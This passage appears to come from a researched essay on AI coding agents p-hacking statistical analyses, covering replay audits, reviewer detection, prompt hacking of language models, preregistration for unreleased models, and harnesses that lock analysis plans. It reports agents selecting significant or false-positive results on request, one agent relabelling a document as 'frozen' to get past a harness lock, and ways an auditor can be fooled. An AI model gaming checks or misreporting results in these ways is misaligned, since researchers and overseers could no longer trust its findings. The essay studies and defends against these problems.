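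The logs show that the replays differed mainly in how they counted employees and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. Luna chose each of these options at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it didn't, and one of them 12.6 times as often.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no measurable selection on the same task. It did not lead with the most compelling result in 97% of replays, and its multiplier was 1.00. It named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, so it might have been relying on memory, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. The same model led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's restraint on one task may not carry over to another.

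### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran, even when nobody asks them to. They mostly use the Bonferroni correction or Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of it. But agents count only the tests they ran, and either method works only if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported had the data been different.

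On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data, and from 12 to 1,252 when the researchers shuffled the restaurants between the two states. Between 25% and 36% of the replays chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so Sol's list was too short for a valid correction. Even so, correcting for that list left little evidence for the finding, whereas the replay correction gives a p-value of 0.053. A longer list would not have helped, because the replays produced 129 different analyses and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 raises the p-value to 1. A harness that counts plans when they are filed avoids this problem.

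The agents also apply their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings and the other three corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent ever returned a corrected p-value as its answer, and only 7% to 25% of the reports of significant findings gave the corrected value in their opening.

These corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol chose the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Sol reported 30 of the 49 effects as significant. When the correction was instead based on the p-values that Sol reports for this analysis when there is no effect, 39 were significant.

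### Reviewers who see only the final report

Journals rely on expert reviewers to catch bad analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether reviewers can also tell when a reported analysis was selectively chosen from many. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code, four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph that gave it a belief about the answer, and also asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Each question had two opposing beliefs, with 20 agents for each belief, which produced 160 reports in total.

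The agents' results tended to match their beliefs. On immigration, the agents estimated how much each extra percentage point of immigrants changes support for welfare, and the two camps' estimates differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same question. The agent camps still differed by 0.8 points after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration and welfare attitudes were unrelated. The camps' results were nearly identical at first, diverged over the ten rounds, and diverged further when each agent picked its final model.

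In one example from the logs, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added further adjustments. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

Reviewers then judged a structured summary of each reported analysis, with about as much detail as a typical article gives. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the two camps passed at similar rates. Each report in a sample of 40 also went to three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field, and a majority passed 31 of the 40. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so that figure is rough. Most of the reported models were defensible, and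 the summaries left out the other 99 that each agent had tried, so the high pass rates don't mean the reviewers were careless. Similarly, an AI reviewer passed 98.5% of Luna's analyses in the minimum-wage replays, although Luna had clearly been selecting for significance.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used an AI auditor that read the entire log of each run. The study tested four language models on three data sets, which covered skin colour and red cards in football; AI assistance for programmers; and television news and political views. Its five prompts ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement of p-hacking. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with sceptical, neutral or favourable prompts, and more than half of those where the prompt told the agent to look for supporting results.

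Depending on the data set, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the sceptical one. Reading the log helps, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the prompt still shifted the conclusions among runs that passed the audit.

Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate but let it choose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which estimator to use. By the standards of Bakker and colleagues' audit, that is a loose plan. Miao and colleagues saw a similar gap between the camps when they repeated their experiment with the target quantity fixed, so naming the quantity in advance evidently doesn't determine the rest of the analysis.

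A written report can also omit choices that the agent made in its final analysis. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, use the term "silent decisions" for those that appear in the code but not in the accompanying text. Their software extracts decisions from the code of many runs and links each one to the lines that carry it out, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

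### Beliefs, requests and verdicts

The studies disagree about whether stating a belief in the prompt is enough to skew an analysis. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Asher and colleagues at Stanford, examined the general question. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) Miao and colleagues summarise this early work as showing that explicit prompts can push agents to inflate their estimates, while neutral prompts, or ones that merely suggest a direction, have modest effects. Similarly, Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between prompts that called the hypothesis plausible and prompts that called it implausible. The large shifts came when they told the agent to look for support.

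In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question, using newer models than Miao and colleagues had used. The agents chose different methods when the prompt gave them an anti-immigration outlook, but their estimates and conclusions hardly changed overall.

The choice of model seems to explain much of this disagreement. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the experiment of Miao and colleagues with the same prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result was almost the same: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects that matched their beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent did. (The published data file assigned some respondents to the wrong countries, but correcting it made little difference.) The newer models can still produce false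 findings. Luna ignored the beliefs in its prompt, but it was also the agent that led with a false positive 98% of the time when someone asked for a compelling finding.

A request can even change an agent's conclusion without changing its numbers. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent left out the rule that turns estimates into a verdict, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to pick one model out of 100, so any bias had to show up in the estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents ran many models and summarized the results, so bias could enter in the summary. A locked plan that specifies every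 regression but no decision rule would still allow this bias.

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared how many models each run planned with how many it fitted. The agents wrote a research design but were not required to follow it. Claude Code planned about 20 models per run and fitted 53 on average, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex planned 19 and fitted 18 on average, but individual runs fitted between 2 and 58. Human teams on the same question planned about 10 and fitted 16. Extra models can be legitimate checks of a result, but they also give the agent more results to choose from.

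### Replays when there is already a plan

None of these studies gave an agent a locked plan and a reason to evade it. The closest is a small test by Gunsilius and colleagues. Luna had a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and had to follow one of three rules. Under the first, it reported a regression named in advance, whatever the result. Under the second, it reported the most negative result on the menu. Under the third, it reported the named regression if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative.

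Luna followed its rule exactly in every replay. The original p-value was 0.026 under all three rules. With the replays, it stayed at 0.026 for the first rule but rose to 0.035 for the second and 0.366 for the third, close to the exact values of 0.038 and 0.350. The agent can therefore stick to a plan when told to, but here it had nothing to gain by deviating.

The first rule also shows how a pilot can go undetected by the method. The named regression happened to give the most negative result of all 108 on the full data. If a researcher had tried all 108, picked this one and then instructed the agent to run it, the replays would look exactly the same, with a multiplier of 1.00 and no correction. The method assumes that the prompt was written without regard to the data, but replays can't test this because they detect only selection by the agent.

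An agent can also hide a pilot from the auditor. Some agents save notes between sessions, and Gunsilius and colleagues treat these notes as part of the prompt, which stays fixed in every replay. If notes from the pilot record that outcome seven looked promising, the agent will go straight to outcome seven in every replay. To detect the pilot's influence, the auditor would have to start the replay from a point before the pilot, which requires knowing that the pilot took place.

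Within those limits, cheap reruns help the auditor as much as the agent. An auditor with the same model, prompt and files can restart an agent without any record of its pilots and have it choose again with different data, which nobody could do with the laboratories in Protzko and colleagues' study. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each 15-minute run. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400, and the 3,000 on the minimum-wage data about $5,000. These sums are too high for checking every routine result but affordable for an important one.

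Miao and colleagues use reruns differently. They keep the data fixed and vary the beliefs in the prompt, which produces a large collection of defensible analyses of one question for about $100. They then calculate an m-value, which is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme, in the same direction, as the reported result. Of the analyses that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked from the collection at random.

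The m-value and the multiplier can lead to different conclusions. Luna's immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was an ordinary result for that question, even though the replays showed that Luna had favoured it for its significance. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the m-value depends on which beliefs the auditor includes, so adding agents with extreme views would make an extreme result look normal.

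The auditor's own choices therefore need a plan too. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that their error guarantee can fail if someone keeps adding replays until the upper bound drops below 0.05. Unless the number of replays is fixed beforehand, an author who wants a clean audit could do this, or repeat the whole audit and report the best one.

In the running example, replays are hardly worth doing. Training twenty new models takes 100 minutes and gives a fresh test of the recipe the agent chose, while repeating its overnight search hundreds of times would take most of a year on one machine. Replays are more useful for data that nobody can collect again, such as an old survey. They don't work for old share prices, because prices on neighbouring days aren't independent.

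## Pilots on AI models, and a test of registering for a model not yet released

In the experiments with coding agents, the AI chose the analysis, but the data described people, restaurants or imaginary trials. In many other studies, researchers measure the AI itself. Some give language models the questions that psychologists normally put to people. Others use a model as an instrument, for instance to label thousands of texts by topic. Pilots are especially revealing in such studies because the researcher can try out the exact run that will be registered.

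A psychologist's pilot on 50 people only partly predicts how the next 50 will respond. But a researcher who sends the same prompt to the same version of a model a week later will get almost the same answers, at least if the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) is zero. The researcher therefore knows the result before registering and can file only plans that will pass. A higher temperature makes single answers vary, but the researcher can repeat the pilot a thousand times and learn the average more precisely than the registered study will. The pilot fails to predict the study mainly when the provider changes the model without changing its name.

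A result found in this way differs from the lucky seeds in the running example because anyone can reproduce it. If an odd prompt makes one model behave strangely, the finding is true of that model with that prompt, but it is a mistake to present it as a fact about language models in general, or about the people who wrote the texts.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much a researcher could gain by searching. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version, she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no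 effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1.

A researcher could therefore report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse. Vaccaro imagines a paper that finds consistent anchoring across three models from different families. Nine models contain 84 possible trios, and the reader doesn't know how many the researcher looked at, so the agreement may not show that the finding is robust.

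Some of this spread is probably real, since models may differ in how much they anchor and some questions may produce more anchoring than others. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor. The simulation shows how much the available answers differ, but doesn't measure how often researchers search for the one they want.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes similar choices in studies that use models to simulate survey respondents. A researcher can put a whole set of questionnaires into one prompt, or send each scale or each item separately. These choices may partly explain why studies reach different conclusions about whether models are good substitutes for people.

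### How often the choice of model and prompt gives a wrong answer

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem for text labelling. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels gave.

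Wrong conclusions can arise even when nobody cheats. With a prompt picked at random, GPT-4o's labels showed an effect for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and the opposite effect 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis, which gives 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest.

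A researcher who picks the model and prompt deliberately can produce wrong results much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive, and for 98.1% of those with a real effect, at least one combination hid it. Even with only the seven best models, which a reviewer would find hard to object to, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect.

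These models are old now, and larger ones made fewer errors. But the gains were shrinking. For example, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the error rate of the Llama 3.1 family only from 37% to 32%. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since people mislabel texts.

If a model tends to read one party's manifestos as more extreme than they are, a larger sample doesn't correct the error and makes the false difference more statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for a mixture of human and uncorrected model labels. They advise researchers to register every model and prompt they will use and to report all the results.

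### Disclosing the pilot or sharing the code

In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers report how many versions of the prompt they piloted, which models they tried, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They also give the exact prompts and model version, and a rule for handling refused or garbled answers. If the design depends on a pilot, they can register the decision rule beforehand, such as giving the model 500 more tokens (short pieces of text) of context if it answers fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly.

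An honest entry helps, because a reader who learns of fifteen discarded prompts knows that the sixteenth may have been chosen for its result. It is less clear how the reader should correct for this. Dividing the significance threshold by sixteen would allow for luck, but if a prompt biases the model, the result will pass any threshold given enough texts. The researcher must also confirm in the template that data collection hasn't begun, which means little if the pilot has already produced the same answers.

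Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about their pilots, but she argues that registration makes lying riskier, especially when they must also share raw outputs and code, because it leaves a record that others can check. Checking might catch a careless researcher, but it is unlikely to catch one who ran the pilots from another account and deleted the outputs.

The economist John Horton objected that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar. The experiments in the original version of his paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023), cost about $50 in total. Instead of a registry, he preferred a norm that anyone should be able to rerun an experiment at the push of a button and see whether slight changes in wording alter the result.

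In a February 2026 revision of the same paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call the underlying problem prompt hacking and recommend public code and many variations of each prompt. In one experiment, they ask models whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated it in ten languages, with ten new scenarios that GPT-4 wrote, and with ten more that GPT-4 wrote to get different answers. Because GPT-4 wrote these scenarios, the researchers had only partial control over them, which makes it harder to choose convenient ones.

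Vaccaro argues that experiments need a locked plan even more when they are cheap to run, and she cites PROSPERO, a register for systematic reviews, as support. Researchers value the register precisely because anyone can re-analyse published studies as often as they like for almost nothing. She adds that shared code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish, and that reviewers seldom have time to try others.

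When someone actually uses Horton's remedy, it seems better than she allows. A sceptic with $50 can try fifty rewordings, which nobody could do with a psychology experiment, and those will expose a finding that depends on one strange prompt. But someone who hacks a result can also choose which variations the paper reports, and the remedy then depends on a reader running others.

### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

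Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, try to make the rehearsal impossible instead of asking researchers to admit to it. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, with as many pilots as they like.
2. The researcher registers the complete procedure, together with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
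3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the procedure on it and reports the result.

When a plan is registered for a model not yet released, the pilot resembles one on separate data, because nobody can try a prompt on that model beforehand. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one model also may not work on the next.

A vague eligibility rule makes the plan loose, because a researcher who dislikes the first result could argue that the model was too small or returned too many unusable answers, and move on to the next model. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and invalid outputs, so that an outsider could decide whether a given release qualifies.

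They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model classifies 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so they take the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, a model reads what 100 people ate on two consecutive days and picks the day on which each person consumed fewer calories. An imaginary researcher claims that a treatment between the two days reduced eating, but there was no treatment, and 49 of the 100 people consumed fewer calories on the second day.

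The team ran 11 configurations, each a combination of a prompt and settings, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations were neutral. Others favoured the desired answer, for instance by suggesting that polished wording may be a sign of AI or describing the diet treatment as promising. A configuration counted as a hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The main measure was how often a hack on one model failed on the next model released.

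| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| Hacks | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that worked again on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Models with at least one hack | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

(One model gave no usable answers on the reviews, and two gave none on the diaries.)

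Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the model just before it, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before the registration, and the team disclosed that they had added it. The addition made the protocol look slightly less effective, since all five hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.3, failed on Grok 4.20.

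The diary results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 53% threshold is so low. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time with 100 pairs, which is more often than the real models did. A hack that worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% rate for all configurations. Many of these hacks may therefore have worked by luck, and testing on a new model filters out luck much as new seeds do in the running example. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect shifts of about three points, and they note that an ordinary 5% test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither reached it again on the next model.

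The peer reviews are a better test of deliberate hacking. In that test, a hack was about twice as likely to work on the next model as a randomly chosen configuration, so some weaknesses pass from model to model. Four of the six hacks that carried over used prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once. With those prompts, three successive models from Google and Anthropic attributed some of the human reviews to AI. The last of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, misattributed up to 13% of them.

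A researcher who expects the protocol could choose a configuration strategically instead of at random. Thomas and colleagues tried two strategies: registering the configuration with the strongest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they restricted the eligible models to a single provider, at least half failed, though these figures are based on few cases.

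They also checked whether the safeguard blocked real effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. The next model confirmed these effects about as often as the same model did on a fresh sample. This check used the same 53% bar, so it doesn't show how much power a stricter test would have.

For a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5. Recruiting a new sample of people takes much longer, but the wait still adds some friction to experiments that are otherwise easy to run.

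### Filing every prompt at once

The wait doesn't get longer if the researcher files more plans. One new model can serve for all of them, and each extra run costs very little. Suppose someone finds five hacks on the current model and registers each one separately. If each fails on the next model with probability 0.73, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.79

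The hacks aren't really independent, since a cautious new model may resist all of them. But the published results contain three cases, all in the diary task, in which five or more hacks worked on one model, and each time exactly one of them also worked on the next model.

The researcher doesn't even need to know which configurations work. Anyone who had registered all eleven before Grok 4.20 came out could have reported a false effect in both tasks, because two of them worked on the reviews and three on the diaries. Of the six models released after the registration, four had at least one hack. Thomas and colleagues mention this to explain why simply waiting for a newer model, without registering anything, gives little protection. It is also a reason to doubt their own protocol when a researcher can file many plans. (On the reviews alone, Grok 4.20 was the only one of the six with a hack,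 so the newer models may be getting harder to fool on that task.)

On the food diaries, a multiplicity correction would have stopped this at the sample size Thomas and colleagues used. With eleven plans and 100 pairs, the second day would need to win at least 64 times, and no combination did. A correction can't help with the peer reviews, where the correct share of AI reviews is taken to be zero, so even one review labelled as AI contradicts that at any significance threshold. The correction works on the diaries only because the sample is small. If a prompt really shifted a model's answers by three points, the result on the full data set of 9,161 pairs would be nearly six standard errors from chance and would stay significant under any reasonable correction. A correction allows only for luck, but a researcher who registers many prompts can also find one that biases the new model.

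Thomas and colleagues recognise that a researcher could privately register many configurations and report only one. They respond that all preregistration has this problem, and that registries already limit it because AsPredicted flags near-duplicate plans and OSF makes plans public after an embargo. They also suggest a public registry for all registered analyses that use language models.

The first safeguard, the duplicate check, works better than usual under this protocol because plans that target the same new model must all arrive before its release. Their author can't space them out by weeks to avoid the check. The template that Thomas and colleagues propose for AsPredicted also requires the exact data set and version, which are harder to disguise than the wording of a hypothesis.

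The answer looks weak against automated filing, though. A person who wants to register eleven versions of a study has to write eleven plans that don't resemble each other, which is tedious enough to put some people off. An agent can rewrite the hypothesis, background and order of analyses in seconds, and can spread the plans over several sites and accounts. The embargo only helps if somebody later searches for the discarded plans and recognises them as versions of the published one, and by then the paper may have been out for a long time.

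A researcher can avoid the duplicate check without disguising anything by registering a single hack, waiting for the next model, and starting again with a new hack if the first one fails. If each hack has a 27% chance of producing a false result, this takes 3.7 models on average. Eligible models came out about every 15 days in the period studied, so the researcher would get a false result in roughly eight weeks, with a correctly dated plan and a model that nobody could have tested beforehand.

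## Reports from harnesses that enforce the lock

A harness runs the analysis as well as storing the plan, so unlike a registry it can block an experiment that departs from the plan. Several teams described such systems in 2026. Their papers are case reports, mostly by the people who built the systems, and no team measured how often an agent could beat the lock when told to try. The reports are useful mainly because the builders describe what went wrong.

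### A harness for trading ideas

In Zhang's open-source loop, a language model proposes trading rules and ordinary code tests them on past prices. The model submits each proposal as a short structured form with an entry time, a condition built from approved observations (such as the market's return since it opened) and one of two approved types of option trade. The code rejects any form with extra fields, unknown terms or values outside the permitted range. In an earlier version the model wrote Python, which let it express things the evaluation code was not designed to handle.

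A campaign runs as follows:

1. Before the first test, the harness hashes the permitted vocabulary, the evaluation code, the data, the assumed trading costs, the number of trials and the pass criteria into one contract. Anyone who changes any of these has to start a new campaign.
2. The model gets a fixed number of trials, for example 50, on the discovery data, which cover the earliest period. The harness rejects duplicates and near-duplicates (the same idea with one number changed) before they use up a trial, and it admits at most two rules from the same family.
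3. The harness picks at most three of the rules that passed every discovery criterion and hashes this shortlist.
4. It tests the shortlist on validation data from a later period. A statistical lower bound on each rule's profit must be above zero, and the harness divides the 5% error allowance by the number of rules on the shortlist.
5. The harness then stops. If someone authorises the final test on the holdout, the most recent data, the harness writes a permanent receipt before it opens them. A crash after that point still uses up the holdout.

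In the running example, this harness would admit at most two of the sixteen warm-up variants. It doesn't need to correct for all 50 trials in step 4, because the validation data played no part in choosing the shortlist. If every rule in a campaign is useless, the chance that any of them passes validation is at most about 5%. The holdout applies its own 5% bound, so roughly one such campaign in 400 would end in a false discovery. This rate assumes that the bounds are accurate on a few months of data and that nobody has used those months before.

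Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns, in which most hypotheses failed. In the most instructive one, the model proposed a trading rule for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule was to sell a same-day put credit spread, an option trade that pays off if the fund doesn't fall much. It applied only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only if the payment received exceeded 10% of the gap between the spread's two strike prices. The table shows the results, including the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit divided by how much profits vary.

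| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Net profit per trade (% of width) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | passed | passed | rejected |

The rule passed eight of the nine holdout criteria. It made money overall, even with doubled costs or without its best day, but it lost money in one half of the period. Zhang rejected it because he had frozen the criteria in advance. Someone free to choose the criteria after seeing the results could have reported a profitable rule that had passed a final test.

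The holdout result of 0.26, down from 3.34, is imprecise. If these are annual Sharpe ratios, as is usual, a ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. A rule with a true ratio of 3 would score 0.26 or less about one time in forty, and a rule with a true ratio of 1.5 about one time in five. The test is therefore good evidence that the earlier figures were inflated, but weak evidence that the rule is worthless.

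The lock also failed when Zhang requested the holdout, because the harness had saved the frozen specification of the rule to a temporary location and the file was gone. He reconstructed the specification and checked that it reproduced the recorded discovery ratio to six decimal places before he opened the holdout. The match is good evidence that he had the right rule, but two rules can make identical trades in one period and different ones later, for instance if they differ in a condition that the first period never triggered. A stored hash of the specification would have shown whether the reconstruction was identical. Zhang's harness now keeps the specification with the ledger.

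### What the count leaves out

Zhang's error allowance resets with each campaign. A rule that sold similar spreads on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, passed discovery and validation but failed a further check that removed the effect of the rising market. Zhang then tested five variants of the trade, repeated the best one on QQQ, and added a filter for calm days, each time under a new contract. All failed. If one had passed, its contract would have recorded a clean preregistered success, even though the idea came from earlier results on much the same period.

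The paper does not describe a penalty that carries over from one campaign to the next, as it would under a spending schedule. But Zhang publishes a table of every campaign, so readers can make a rough correction. One of the two results that survived their tests is that stocks with a large share of trading off the public exchanges tend to have lower returns afterwards. Its t-statistics (the effect divided by its standard error) range from −3.1 to −5.8. The weakest corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, which stays just under 0.05 when multiplied by 24, the number of campaigns.

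The other survivor is harder to assess. Zhang had registered the hypothesis that stocks making an unusual jump would keep moving in the same direction. The data did not support it, but the campaign found that the day's losers rebounded after market-wide crashes. Zhang counts this as meeting a preregistered standard, but the paper doesn't say when he wrote the rebound hypothesis down. If he wrote it after seeing these data, it needs to be tested on new data.

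The QQQ rule came from what Zhang calls the proposer's thirteenth run. He doesn't say how many rules the first twelve runs tested, or whether they used the same validation period. If each run was a full campaign that could send three rules to validation, up to 39 rules could have competed on the same six months. With a 5% false-pass rate per run, thirteen independent runs of useless rules would produce at least one false pass about half the time. The shortlist correction covers only a single campaign, so the holdout had to catch the error.

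The holdout therefore needs the most protection, but Zhang writes that this one is used up only "for this candidate". That wording could allow another rule to be tested on the same months, and the campaigns on traded option prices share one set of dates. If the next rule doesn't depend on the first result, it has its own 5% chance of passing the holdout by luck, so the chance that at least one rule passes this way grows with each rule tested. The problem is worse if the next rule's author has read the first result, because they know that selling puts early in the week earned little from February to August 2026 and can propose a rule that avoids the bad weeks. The reusable holdout prevents this by giving the data one budget for all candidates.

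Zhang does treat these periods as scarce. He left one holdout unread because every candidate had already failed validation, so the result could not have changed anything. He also reports using another before anyone had measured the trading costs it depended on, and he now has a written rule against doing so. But the paper doesn't describe a control that would stop a less careful user from opening the same six months for twenty different trading rules. The main limit is that each new six-month holdout takes six months to collect.

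### Locks that people replaced

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and then recommends one set of growing conditions. In the preregistered study, three low-cost language models did worse on 48 unseen sites than a numerical optimiser that started from a standard grower's settings. The run would not start unless the hashes of 167 code and configuration files matched the locked versions. The lock also fixed the prompts and the model identities. The team locked the analysis code separately, before any official score existed.

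The lock did not cover the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng had saved them in a version of their code repository that they uploaded before the run, but they recorded the documents' hashes only afterwards. The hashes can confirm that the documents match the saved version, but the date it was saved has to come from the repository's history. The omission probably matters little here, because the locked analysis code already fixed the tests. It would matter more in a study where the documents were the only statement of the hypothesis.

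A larger change came after the first results, when the team found that its software passed the greenhouse settings to the optimiser in the wrong order. They corrected this under a new lock, reran all 192 of the optimiser's campaigns and redid the 26 language-model campaigns that the error had affected. The correction made the optimiser much stronger. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, had trailed it by a non-significant 1.43 euros per square metre and now trailed it by 3.99 euros (p < 0.001).

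A correction that turns a weak headline result into a strong one deserves suspicion, because people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. In this case the mistake was easy to demonstrate, since it had doubled one prediction tool's error on separate development data. Ding and Feng also kept the prompts identical and published the original and corrected results side by side. Their eight numbered locks (one of which they never used) show that a team can replace a lock whenever it has a reason, so readers need to see the old version, the new version and what the team knew when it switched.

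The same team had already replaced its optimiser after a pilot. On eight pilot sites, the simpler optimiser named in the original plan scored 7.30 euros below the grower's settings, which required no experiments. Ding and Feng reported the pilot, chose the replacement on development sites and used new sites for the test. This is the harmless kind of pilot described earlier, but it still changed the comparison, because a stronger optimiser makes the language models look worse.

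*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a commercial harness for long projects that makes such changes a formal procedure. An experiment can't start without a frozen plan, and the harness checks each of the experiment's settings against it. The agent must give a reason to amend the plan, and the harness keeps the old version and records which version each run used. But it counts only the commitments in the latest version when it tallies how many the project has met, so that abandoned commitments don't hold up the project. An agent could therefore drop a failed condition, give a plausible reason and finish with every remaining commitment counted as met, although the dropped condition would still appear in the old version.

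In one of the team's own campaigns, an agent tried to get around the lock more directly. After the harness rejected its attempt to freeze a document, the agent saved the document again with a label that marked it as frozen. The harness now rejects that label unless the freezing tool wrote it.

### Logs of hypotheses and failures

Other systems are designed to keep failures in the record. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, describes a harness in which a language model proposes changes to a training program and separate code accepts or rejects them. The harness creates a marker file before each trial. If the trial crashes, the marker remains, and no other trial can start until someone records the failure. Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks and published the trial ledgers.

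Wong compared this with a loop that logs only successful trials. That loop left no record of 43 of its 50 trials, which follows from its design, since all 43 failed. In one of its two campaigns every trial failed, so the ledger was empty.

A complete ledger doesn't guarantee that the improvements it records are real. Wong's harness keeps any change that beats the best score so far and runs no significance test. In a 20-trial campaign on a detector task, this raised the score from 0.775 to 0.783, but the unchanged program had scored between 0.771 and 0.811 across five seeds.

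Wong also reports that in 15 campaigns a script failed to reset the training program, so the conditions under comparison did not start from the same point. After hashes of the program's state revealed the mistake, Wong's scripts deleted those campaigns' ledgers from outside the harness and reran the campaigns under the same names. The reason was good, but the append-only rule applied only to the harness, so anyone with access to the disk could ignore it. Readers know about these deletions because Wong disclosed them; the files would look just as tidy if someone had deleted 15 campaigns for their disappointing results.

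*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which records hypotheses instead of trials. Each hypothesis, including any that the agent refutes or shelves, has its own hash-chained history. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises it as it adds evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. In one run on crystal structures, the agent proposed sixteen hypotheses and resolved them all.

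These thresholds are weaker than they look, because the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Hypotheses it made by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. They also report that the final rules made correct predictions about compounds the agent had not yet examined, which is better evidence than the probabilities.

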